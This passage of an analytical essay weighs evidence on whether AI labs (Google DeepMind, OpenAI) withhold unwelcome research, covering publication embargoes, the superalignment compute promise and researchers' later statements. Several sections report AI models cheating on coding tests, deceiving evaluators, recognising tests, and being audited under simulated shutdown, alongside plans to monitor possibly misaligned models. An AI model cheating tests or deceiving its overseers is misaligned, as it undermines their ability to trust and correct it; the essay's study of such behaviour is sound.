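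These changes made the process clearer, but the lawyers kept their role in it. In October 2021 Jack Clark, a former OpenAI employee who had co-founded Anthropic, asked why he would collaborate with people at Google if "some invisible group of people" would get inside the paper. The Next Web (2021) quoted him in an opinion piece sharply critical of Google. Clark was by then a competitor, but readers face the problem he described because the reviewers' names don't appear on the paper alongside the researchers'.

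### DeepMind's delayed papers

Google merged its Brain research team, where Carlini had started, into DeepMind in 2023. Two years later the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers and required researchers to get several approvals.

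Some papers never came out. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities because they did not want to appear "hostile". DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to the field.

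Most of this looks like competitive secrecy. If DeepMind delays a paper on a faster training method, it denies its rivals the method, and outsiders learn nothing about whether its researchers are worried. Withholding a comparison in which Gemini, Google's main AI model, loses to a rival is harder to classify. It is ordinary marketing if the test was in mathematics, but if the test measured how easily a user can get help with a weapon, the company has hidden a safety finding, even if its only motive was embarrassment. A flaw in OpenAI's model also matters to that model's users, even if DeepMind stays quiet about it out of politeness. None of these outlets describes DeepMind blocking a paper because it argued that AI might escape human control.

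The embargo also makes silence weaker evidence of bad news, because a lab that routinely waits six months to publish delays good and bad results alike. A safety finding can lose much of its value in that time, because users may have moved on to a newer model.

Carlini gave the clearest first-hand account from someone who worked on security. He left for Anthropic in March 2025, a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He wrote that scientific papers should be free of "the puff of a PR release" and the hedging of a legal brief. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He seemed to outsiders to publish freely only because he was willing to "just force my way through", whatever the rules. If he was typical, a long list of published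 security papers partly reflects how stubborn the researchers were.

He chose not to make his specific complaints public, so his post does not show that DeepMind suppressed any particular finding. He also praised the publication policy of his new employer, a direct competitor. But the post matches the complaint in his 2021 email, which he wrote for colleagues rather than the public, so he probably did not invent the grievance to justify changing jobs. He also wrote in the post that he did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though with wide uncertainty, so he was not a pessimist about superintelligence whom Google had silenced.

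Departures since then provide weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks researchers and engineers. DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including large pay offers from competitors, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

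If fear about safety were driving people out, we might expect them to avoid companies they considered less careful. Of those who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures cover all research and advanced engineering staff, so the pattern could differ among the much smaller number who work on safety.

### The 2025 safety paper

On April 2, 2025, the day after the Financial Times story, DeepMind announced a long paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The official announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and said that it could arrive "within the coming years". The paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 authors and sets out a plan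 for preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole.

The plan depends on four assumptions, which the authors state openly:

- **No human ceiling.** They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human ability. People may be unable to supervise such systems alone, so the plan uses AI to help.
- **Timelines.** They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They therefore prefer safety methods that fit into today's way of training models and that a company could apply quickly.
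- **Acceleration.** AI that automates research could help to build better AI, which would speed up research again. In that case people would have little time to react to new problems.
- **Continuity.** They expect no sudden large jump in general ability from a gradual increase in computing power and research effort. This lets them test their methods as models improve.

The plan depends on the last assumption. The authors write that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. A company gains little by publishing that sentence, so it is good evidence that the authors mean it. The statement about 2030 is more ambiguous because it also advertises how fast the technology is moving.

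Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. In an extended abstract of several pages, Shah and colleagues explain how these defences would work but do not estimate how likely they are to fail. They expect severe harm from an AI's honest mistakes to be significantly less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment, but the abstract gives no numerical estimate for any of these dangers.

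The authors also plan only for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. Researchers with very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe could all sign this paper, because they would want the same two defences and could accept a word like "plausible". The paper is good evidence of what its authors were prepared to plan around, but not of whether they expect the plan to succeed.

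### Speaking in one's own name

Rohin Shah is the paper's first author and DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he supplied some of what was missing. He began by emphasising that his opinions were his own, not Google's or DeepMind's. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that if Shah were representing DeepMind, "it might sound more like a press release."

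Shah was more optimistic than a reader of the paper might have guessed. In the transcript, which a reader posted to the forum LessWrong as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Wiblin summarised Shah's view: catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen, and ordinary alignment techniques will probably prevent it. Shah did not dispute this. He thinks the arguments for catastrophe show that it is plausible, which justifies a lot of work to prevent it, but not that it is likely.

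One such argument is that developers might accidentally teach AI systems to deceive them. Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But he expected companies to train AI on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so a dishonest system would probably learn to cheat for a high score within that time. He saw no reason to expect it to try to take over the world by default, since that serves a much longer-term goal. He also expected many problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them, which is the continuity assumption again.

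The good behaviour of existing models did little to reassure him. His first worry was the prospect of AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and he did not think current systems had reached that point. So the success of alignment methods so far is not much evidence about whether they will work later. He was speaking before Anthropic released the third version of its scaling policy in early 2026, so "current" in his remarks excludes most of that year's models.

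Shah's optimism suits his employer. Even with a disclaimer that Google hasn't adopted his opinions, an employee who thought the company reckless might not say so on a podcast. What he said before he worked there is better evidence that he is sincere. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he told the research group AI Impacts there was about a 90% chance that AI would turn out safe even without extra effort from people concerned with the long-term future.

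The interview is weak evidence of what the other 29 authors believe. In 2022 DeepMind's alignment team published a poll of its members on a well-known list of arguments for AI doom, and the members disagreed about many of the arguments. Personal statements can show such disagreements, but they come only from people willing to speak, who may not be typical of their colleagues.

Shah also explained why his team publishes no complete plan for superintelligence. It usually looks between three months and five years ahead and asks which problems the next systems could bring. If it isn't ready for them, the options include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. He said the aim isn't "Know how to align ASI [superintelligence], or else do nothing". The omission from the paper is therefore deliberate, and it isn't evidence that the team has a solution or has given up on finding one. A commenter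 on the LessWrong post objected that if current systems reveal so little about future ones, this could just as well be a reason for pessimism. Shah would presumably answer that ignorance alone doesn't make catastrophe likely, but it doesn't make safety likely either, so much of his optimism rests on his judgment that the arguments for catastrophe are weak.

Shah was more confident about his employer's wording. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and about anything else it says it is doing, so he finds its statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Critics had called the first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework weak because it never used the word "commit". Shah thought the framework gave the public a more accurate picture of what the company would do. Anthropic's first scaling policy was full of commitments, and later versions weakened or dropped many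 of them.

He has an obvious interest in praising Google, but outsiders can test this claim by comparing Google's promises with its conduct. The claim also fits the edits of 2020. Lawyers who remove the word "concerns" because it might embarrass the company later will remove a rash promise for the same reason. Their caution makes Google's publications a better guide to what the company will do than to how worried its researchers are.

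## OpenAI's economic research: findings said to be held back

The complaint about OpenAI is that managers became reluctant to publish some research at all. That leaves no edited sentences to compare, unlike at Google, where leaked drafts showed which words changed when the company reviewed its researchers' papers. Most of the evidence about OpenAI is what people told reporters.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the damage AI could do to the economy. Its sources were four people it agreed not to name, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said the change had contributed to at least two people leaving the company's economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult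 to publish high-quality research there. In a farewell message he told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns on Slack. He wrote that he did not object to discussing "hard subjects", but that OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, so it should "build the solutions" and not only raise problems. Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesman, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024.

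| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI grew reluctant to publish unfavourable economic findings | Four unnamed people |
| This contributed to at least two departures | The same four people |
| Cunningham complained of advocacy in his farewell message | Unnamed people who described the message |
| Kwon told staff to build solutions as well as raise problems | A copy of his message that WIRED obtained |
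| OpenAI expanded its economic research | A named spokesman |

The four sources may have worked together and discussed the matter, which would make their accounts less independent. Cunningham declined to comment. Kwon's message is better evidence because WIRED had the text and he wrote it for colleagues, but it fits two policies. OpenAI could publish a problem and then work on it, or keep the problem quiet until it had something to offer. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI held findings back, since a team can grow while its least welcome findings stay unpublished.

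Cunningham's published work contains no sign of the dispute. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study he wrote with Chatterji and others, came out in the month he left, but readers could not have learned from it that he thought good research had become hard to publish at OpenAI.

### The five dropped studies

WIRED's sources described a general reluctance. In spring 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined five specific projects. The social scientist Kyle Saunders listed their subjects in *AI Politics 13*: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap in use, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts.

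Chatterji reports to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The economists therefore work under the executive in charge of the company's political and public relations.

Lehane told Sun on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics", and as Saunders noted, Lehane did not deny dropping some kinds of research. A preference for applied work is a reasonable ground for dropping long-run forecasts about a technology only a few years old, but "theoretical" poorly describes a study that counts how many women or rural people use ChatGPT.

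"Killed or sidelined" also covers both stopping a study before it has results, which leaves the public ignorant but conceals no finding, and shelving a finished study, which conceals what the company learned. Saunders thinks Sun's reporting suggests that the forecasts were finished, but outsiders don't know what any of the five studies found or would have found. OpenAI was evidently willing to discuss the gender gap when it was closing, because it had already published good news on the subject. *How People Use ChatGPT* estimated that the share of users with typically feminine first names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

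Sun's sources also said OpenAI had a rule against releasing anything about a problem until it had a solution, which is the stricter reading of Kwon's message. Suppose a company with this rule knows of 20 problems and has solved eight. Outsiders would read only about those eight and may conclude that the company solves what it finds, while its researchers know that 12 problems remain unsolved. There is no public evidence that OpenAI applies the rule to alignment research, but if it did, the hardest problems would stay hidden longest because nobody can solve them yet.

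### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has since published some unwelcome numbers. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, into four groups. He put 18% of jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation and another 24% in occupations that "may see declining employment" even though people remain necessary for key tasks. He placed 12% in occupations that could grow because of AI and expected the other 46% to see less immediate change. The first two groups total 42%, or about 62 million jobs, though Richmond stressed that he was mapping where pressure might appear first, not forecasting losses.

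Richmond's method has a weak step, which he disclosed. Whether AI shrinks an occupation depends partly on how much more of its output people buy when the price falls. If they buy a lot more, employers may need as many workers as before. Richmond had no direct measurements of this for most occupations, so he asked OpenAI's own GPT models to estimate how demand would respond to a 10% price cut. Those estimates help determine whether a heavily exposed job counts as growing or shrinking.

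Richmond also used official figures to compare unemployment across his groups in early 2024 and early 2026. It rose from 3.3% to 3.6% in the jobs at highest risk, and from 4.5% to 5.1% in the jobs he expected to change least. This result is convenient for OpenAI, but he warned that the situation could change rapidly.

The company's summary for a wider audience was gentler. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published in the Global Affairs section of its website, described the 24% as "likely to reorganize". Richmond had used that label too, but in his key findings he had put the possible decline in employment beside it. The summary said only that AI could reduce the labour required for "some activities", though it also cautioned that the unemployment figures do not prove AI is having no effect. Morningstar carried an article that presented the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts,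 with "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk.

Richmond's study is evidence against the claim that OpenAI publishes nothing unfavourable about jobs. It is much weaker evidence against the rule that Sun's sources described, because Richmond proposed a policy response for each of the four groups. It also came out after the WIRED article, when OpenAI had a reason to look candid. Managers probably had not held it back in 2025, since it uses unemployment data from the first quarter of 2026.

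OpenAI's later publications have focused more on how work is changing than on who is losing it. Chin and Richmond (2026), in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages in their sample were about tasks historically associated with another occupation, and suggested that AI may broaden people's roles. In November 2026, also in *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported shifting demand for freelancers and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Independent researchers who followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026 warned, as UCLA Anderson Review reported, that AI may make workers more interchangeable and so reduce the advantage of better-qualified ones. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI's headline findings are the ones a company selling AI would prefer.

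### From economics to safety

The dispute about economic research might be relevant to alignment research, mainly because Miles Brundage, who worked on safety policy, complained about publication limits before Cunningham did. Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024. When he left, the company disbanded the team and moved its economists under Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

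Brundage wrote in a farewell post that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him because OpenAI had become so high-profile and its publications faced review from so many angles. He accepted that a company may reasonably impose some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish for more independence, and did not name a blocked paper. His complaint is still stronger evidence than an anonymous one because he signed it and knew the rules firsthand.

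OpenAI's leaders also have similar incentives on both subjects, since findings about lost jobs or uncontrollable AI can lead to regulation or alarm the public. Fortune recalled that Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, even though OpenAI had not published the paper.

The comparison with alignment research is weakest where the researchers report to different managers. Chatterji's team is under global affairs, whereas alignment researchers normally report to research executives, who may care more about their standing with other scientists. The same people may give final approval to both kinds of research, but OpenAI has not made its approval chain public. Legal requirements also differ, since California's SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments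 but does not cover findings about jobs. Outsiders can also repeat many alignment experiments on downloadable models, but only OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

Warning about job losses can also serve a company's commercial interest. Employers may buy an AI system because it replaces labour, so such a warning can advertise the product, as a warning about extinction can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly predicted that AI could automate much white-collar work. According to Saunders, Anthropic also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool worked little faster and understood their work less well. A company with the same incentives as OpenAI can evidently decide to publish such findings.

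### Safety work that stays inside

A company's unpublished safety work doesn't always reflect badly on it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving the company. He wrote that more people worked on safety there than its online critics suggest. Most of them dealt with practical risks, such as self-harm, help with biological weapons, and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as AI that seeks power. He said that most of the safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it.

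French-Owen was not a safety researcher and gave no count, so "most" is an impression. But he had no evident grievance, and publishing the work he described would mostly have improved OpenAI's reputation. If a company leaves even work that would make it look good unpublished, a missing paper is weaker evidence that it is hiding something, as with DeepMind's embargo. A recent OpenAI job notice for an *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* suggests that publication is a secondary purpose of such research. The job is to study AI's effects on well-being and social connection, inform product and policy decisions and, "where appropriate", contribute to publications.

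For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and three co-authors looked for gaps in what companies do publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178, about one in eight, concerned safety or reliability. They then compared the topics covered by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those covered by six American universities. Company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. Strauss's team found little on medicine, finance, misinformation, addictive features, false answers or copyright, the subject that Google's lawyers cut from Nicholas Carlini's paper.

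Strauss and his co-authors could count only published research, so they could not distinguish a study that a company suppressed from one that nobody started. Alignment was among the best-covered topics, so their count gives no reason to think companies avoid the subject. But the count cannot show whether the alignment papers included the discouraging results.

### Telling the reasons apart

A company may withhold research because criminals could use it, nobody has time to write it up, rivals would benefit, or it is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot observe the reason directly, but each one should leave different evidence.

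| Reason | What a reader should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The company announces the finding, leaves out the dangerous details and briefs governments or other labs |
| Staff time | Good and bad results are equally likely to be missing, and the company lets staff post rough notes or outsiders finish the work |
| Trade secrets | The gaps concern methods and costs, flattering results are missing too, and papers appear once rivals have caught up |
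| Embarrassment | Good results appear while bad ones from similar data do not, public relations staff make the decision, and papers appear after a leak |

Concern about misuse cannot explain the absence of any of the five economic studies, because findings on subjects like the gender gap would not help anyone build a weapon. Trade secrecy might explain the absence of the environmental one, because the electricity used per query hints at a model's size and running cost. But in June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. Publishing a reassuring average while dropping the full study suggests embarrassment more than secrecy, though the full study would also have told rivals more. Secrecy about customers became a weaker excuse in October 2026,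 when OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) provided data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries.

A lack of staff time could still explain why each of the five studies went unpublished. To rule that out, outsiders would need a list of every study the team started, to check whether those with unwelcome findings went unpublished more often than those with welcome ones.

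OpenAI has made a partial check of this kind possible. In June 2026 it invited outside economists to study AI's effects using its data, with the aim of producing "credible, independent evidence" (OpenAI, 2026). Each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. In the call for proposals, OpenAI promised the economists independence in design and analysis, but it will coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". That last condition could justify almost any change of tone. A project can also meet the minimum requirement with a memo that need not be public.

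But OpenAI has named the economists it chose, including Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of Chicago. Their projects should last no more than a year, so by late 2027 anyone will be able to count how many have led to a public paper and ask the economists without one what happened to their projects.

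## OpenAI's superalignment programme: the announcement and later accounts

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, signed the post. Both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike has since written about alignment while working at a rival company, and Sutskever has testified under oath, so outsiders can compare the announcement with what both men said after they left.

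### Beliefs, a goal and a promise

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling it. The main alignment method at the time trained models using human ratings of their answers. Leike and Sutskever expected this method to fail for superintelligence because people can't reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are.

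They proposed to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and let it do much of the remaining work. To train it, they would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its output. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI's earlier alignment programme already included training AI to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

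The post mixes several kinds of statement, which need different tests.

| Statement in July 2023 | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no solution for controlling superintelligence | Belief | The authors privately thought they had one |
| Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Belief | The authors privately ruled that out |
| "A focused, concerted effort can solve this problem" | Belief | The authors privately expected to fail |
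| Solve the core technical challenges in four years | Goal | OpenAI made little effort to reach it |
| Dedicate 20% of the computing power secured to date | Promise | The computing power did not arrive |

Missing the goal would not show that anyone was insincere, because the announcement called it "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed. The announcement also set a strict standard for success, requiring evidence that would convince other experts in machine learning and safety. The four years run until July 2027.

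The post was also a job advertisement. Its closing appeal, to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, described the problem as tractable. Few people would apply to work on a hopeless problem, so the optimism was useful for recruiting whether or not the authors felt it. Admitting that no solution existed was riskier for OpenAI, because the company was trying to build very powerful AI, but it could also attract ambitious applicants.

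Leike was blunter in a podcast interview soon afterwards. He said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps nobody alive today could solve that problem. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier, and that those models could then help align the generation after. The announcement described the same plan, but someone who had read only "can solve this problem" might have thought he expected his team to find the answer themselves.

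### What happened to the 20%

At the time, OpenAI's promise of computing power impressed even people who disliked the plan. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but was deeply sceptical that the approach would make the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% "is not a small amount", AIwire reported.

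OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Six unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it received its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget and never got anything close to 20%. They said executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

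Leike had already made part of this complaint under his own name. According to CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not retract what he had said about alignment in 2023. He still called the research crucial and complained that the company had made it harder to do.

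It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). If it meant 20% in each of the four years, researchers should have had 20,000 chips from the start. If it meant 5% a year, they should have had 5,000. If it meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, they could have started with 1,000 or 2,000. The sources' account rules out only that the team had 20,000.

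The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and a million later, the promised 20,000 would be 2% of the later total. A reader who remembered "20% of compute" would expect 200,000.

In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon replied for the company that it continued to uphold the commitment, but did not say how much computing power it had used so far. He described a promise to give "AI safety" at least 20% of the resources secured by July 2023, over "a multi-year period". He added that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team.

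The announcement partly supports Kwon's account of the team. It called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute. His letter differs from the announcement on what the computing power was for. In 2023 OpenAI had promised it for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had described that work as additional to making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If any safety work counts, OpenAI could keep its promise by safety-testing its next product. The letter also replaced "four years" with an unspecified period.

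Press coverage then made the promise even less clear. NDTV reported that OpenAI would continue to allocate "20% of its computing resources" to safety-related research, but omitted that this meant only the resources the company had secured by July 2023. Kwon's sentence included that limit, but few readers would have noticed how much it narrowed the promise.

OpenAI's leaders may never have intended to provide the computing power, or they may have changed their minds when chips became scarce and the team lost its protector. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. Their account fits a change of mind, but another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which is harder to reconcile with a serious promise. Both accounts could be accurate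 if an early shortage later became severe.

OpenAI's promise of computing power is weak evidence of whether Leike and Sutskever were sincere. They signed it, but they depended on other executives to provide the chips. Leike probably expected to get them, since he praised the promise publicly and then resigned partly because his team was short of computing power. Readers can most safely conclude that a researcher who signs a company's promise hopes the company will keep it.

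When the team ended, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them isolated. Holmes took that argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but agreed that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described a change of emphasis in their reply to Leike, saying they wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean giving much more weight to models under development than to theories about controlling future ones. In 2023, the company had chosen superintelligence as its target because that was the harder problem.

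### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued it over its conversion to a for-profit business, and several people had to testify under oath in the case. Lying under oath is a crime, so sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a post on social media. Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty and the company's structure, and only some of it is relevant to alignment.

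Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote, which means he was already doing so in July 2023, when he put his name to the superalignment announcement. The announcement made a promise that depended on Altman's company keeping its word, and it gave no sign that Sutskever was thinking about removing him.

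Sutskever's farewell message is harder to reconcile with the testimony. In May 2024 he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati (Fortune, 2024). Six months earlier he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman and then voted to fire him.

Sutskever could have changed his mind between writing the memo and leaving, and he had publicly regretted his part in the firing within days. He could also have thought that a dishonest chief executive could still oversee the building of safe AI. But he had strong reasons to be polite whatever he thought. Under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, departing staff who criticised the company risked losing their shares, and his own stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*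 (2026). His warm farewell is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what he believed. The memo is much better evidence because he wrote it in private, before there was a lawsuit.

Ilya Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he left OpenAI because he "had a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. His testimony does not support the simplest account of his departure, that he left because OpenAI had abandoned safety. The vision led to Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in June 2024. The company's name suggests that he still considered making superintelligence safe important and solvable, though he would have struggled to raise money for the company while saying otherwise.

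Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team that Miles Brundage led, supported Leike's complaint about priorities. According to NeuronFeed, she testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and that people commonly talked about safety there, but that it became more like a product company over time. As an example, she said Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed such releases, had evaluated it. Her account is about the company's general direction and does not cover how many chips the superalignment team received.

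An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle what happened to the 20%.

### Leike's views after he left

Readers can check whether researchers meant what they published by comparing it with what they say after changing employers. Leike is the best subject for this comparison because he wrote about alignment before, during and after the superalignment programme.

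Jan Leike was publicly optimistic before the team existed. In 2022 he explained why in a personal blog post that Longterm Wiki has preserved. In July 2023 he defended the plan and the four-year deadline at length in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, and in January 2026 he returned to the subject on his blog with *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

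Leike repeated all the main claims of 2023. He wrote that aligning superintelligence "to this day" remained an unsolved problem. He still thought that researchers should build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do the work, rather than try to align superintelligence directly. He now thought such a model was in sight, because Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour.

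Leike called this "the most optimistic I've been about alignment", mainly because of results from automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system judges the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. Leike admitted that the measure was very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but when his colleagues removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better.

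He also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer, but had not made much progress and did not really know why. Alignment research is itself such a task, though he thought there were ways around this. He added that people could still read and understand what their models did, so they were working "on easy mode".

His continued optimism after leaving OpenAI would be stronger evidence that the 2023 post was sincere if he had moved to a university instead of Anthropic, which also benefits if people think alignment is solvable. Suppose a genuine optimist has a 0.8 probability of still writing optimistically after changing jobs, while someone who had only been repeating OpenAI's position has a probability of 0.2 at a university and 0.6 at Anthropic. The likelihood ratio is then 4 for a move to a university but only 4/3 for a move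 to Anthropic, so his optimism is weak evidence of sincerity.

Leike's resignation is better evidence of what he believed than his choice of employer. Someone who privately thought alignment hopeless would have had less reason to quit over computing power, since more chips would not have helped. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Anyone who shares that view can be both optimistic about the problem and angry about the budget, as Leike seems to have been.

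Leopold Aschenbrenner's later writing provides a further check. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the announcement but fired him in April 2024, after which he had no obvious reason to please the company. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that still described control of much smarter AI as an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that it could easily go wrong if AI advanced very quickly. He was then starting an investment firm focused on AI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

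Leike's blog post also gives reason for caution about relying on such public statements. Early in 2025 he became "pretty nervous" because new models were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and he wrote a memo about it for colleagues at Anthropic. The public learned of the memo only in January 2026, when he reported that it "didn't age well". Anthropic and its competitors had published many of the test results that worried him, so he was not hiding the facts. But outsiders did not learn that one of the field's leading optimists had been worried until he no longer was. It is unclear whether he would have published the memo if the models had kept getting worse.

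Leike may be wrong even though he is sincere. A commenter on the post objected that if copies of one model do most alignment research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and there may be no independent researchers to catch them. Leike also expressed his optimism in January, before the security incidents of mid-2026, which his successor as OpenAI's most prominent writer on alignment had to take into account.

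### Pachocki's essay of September 2026

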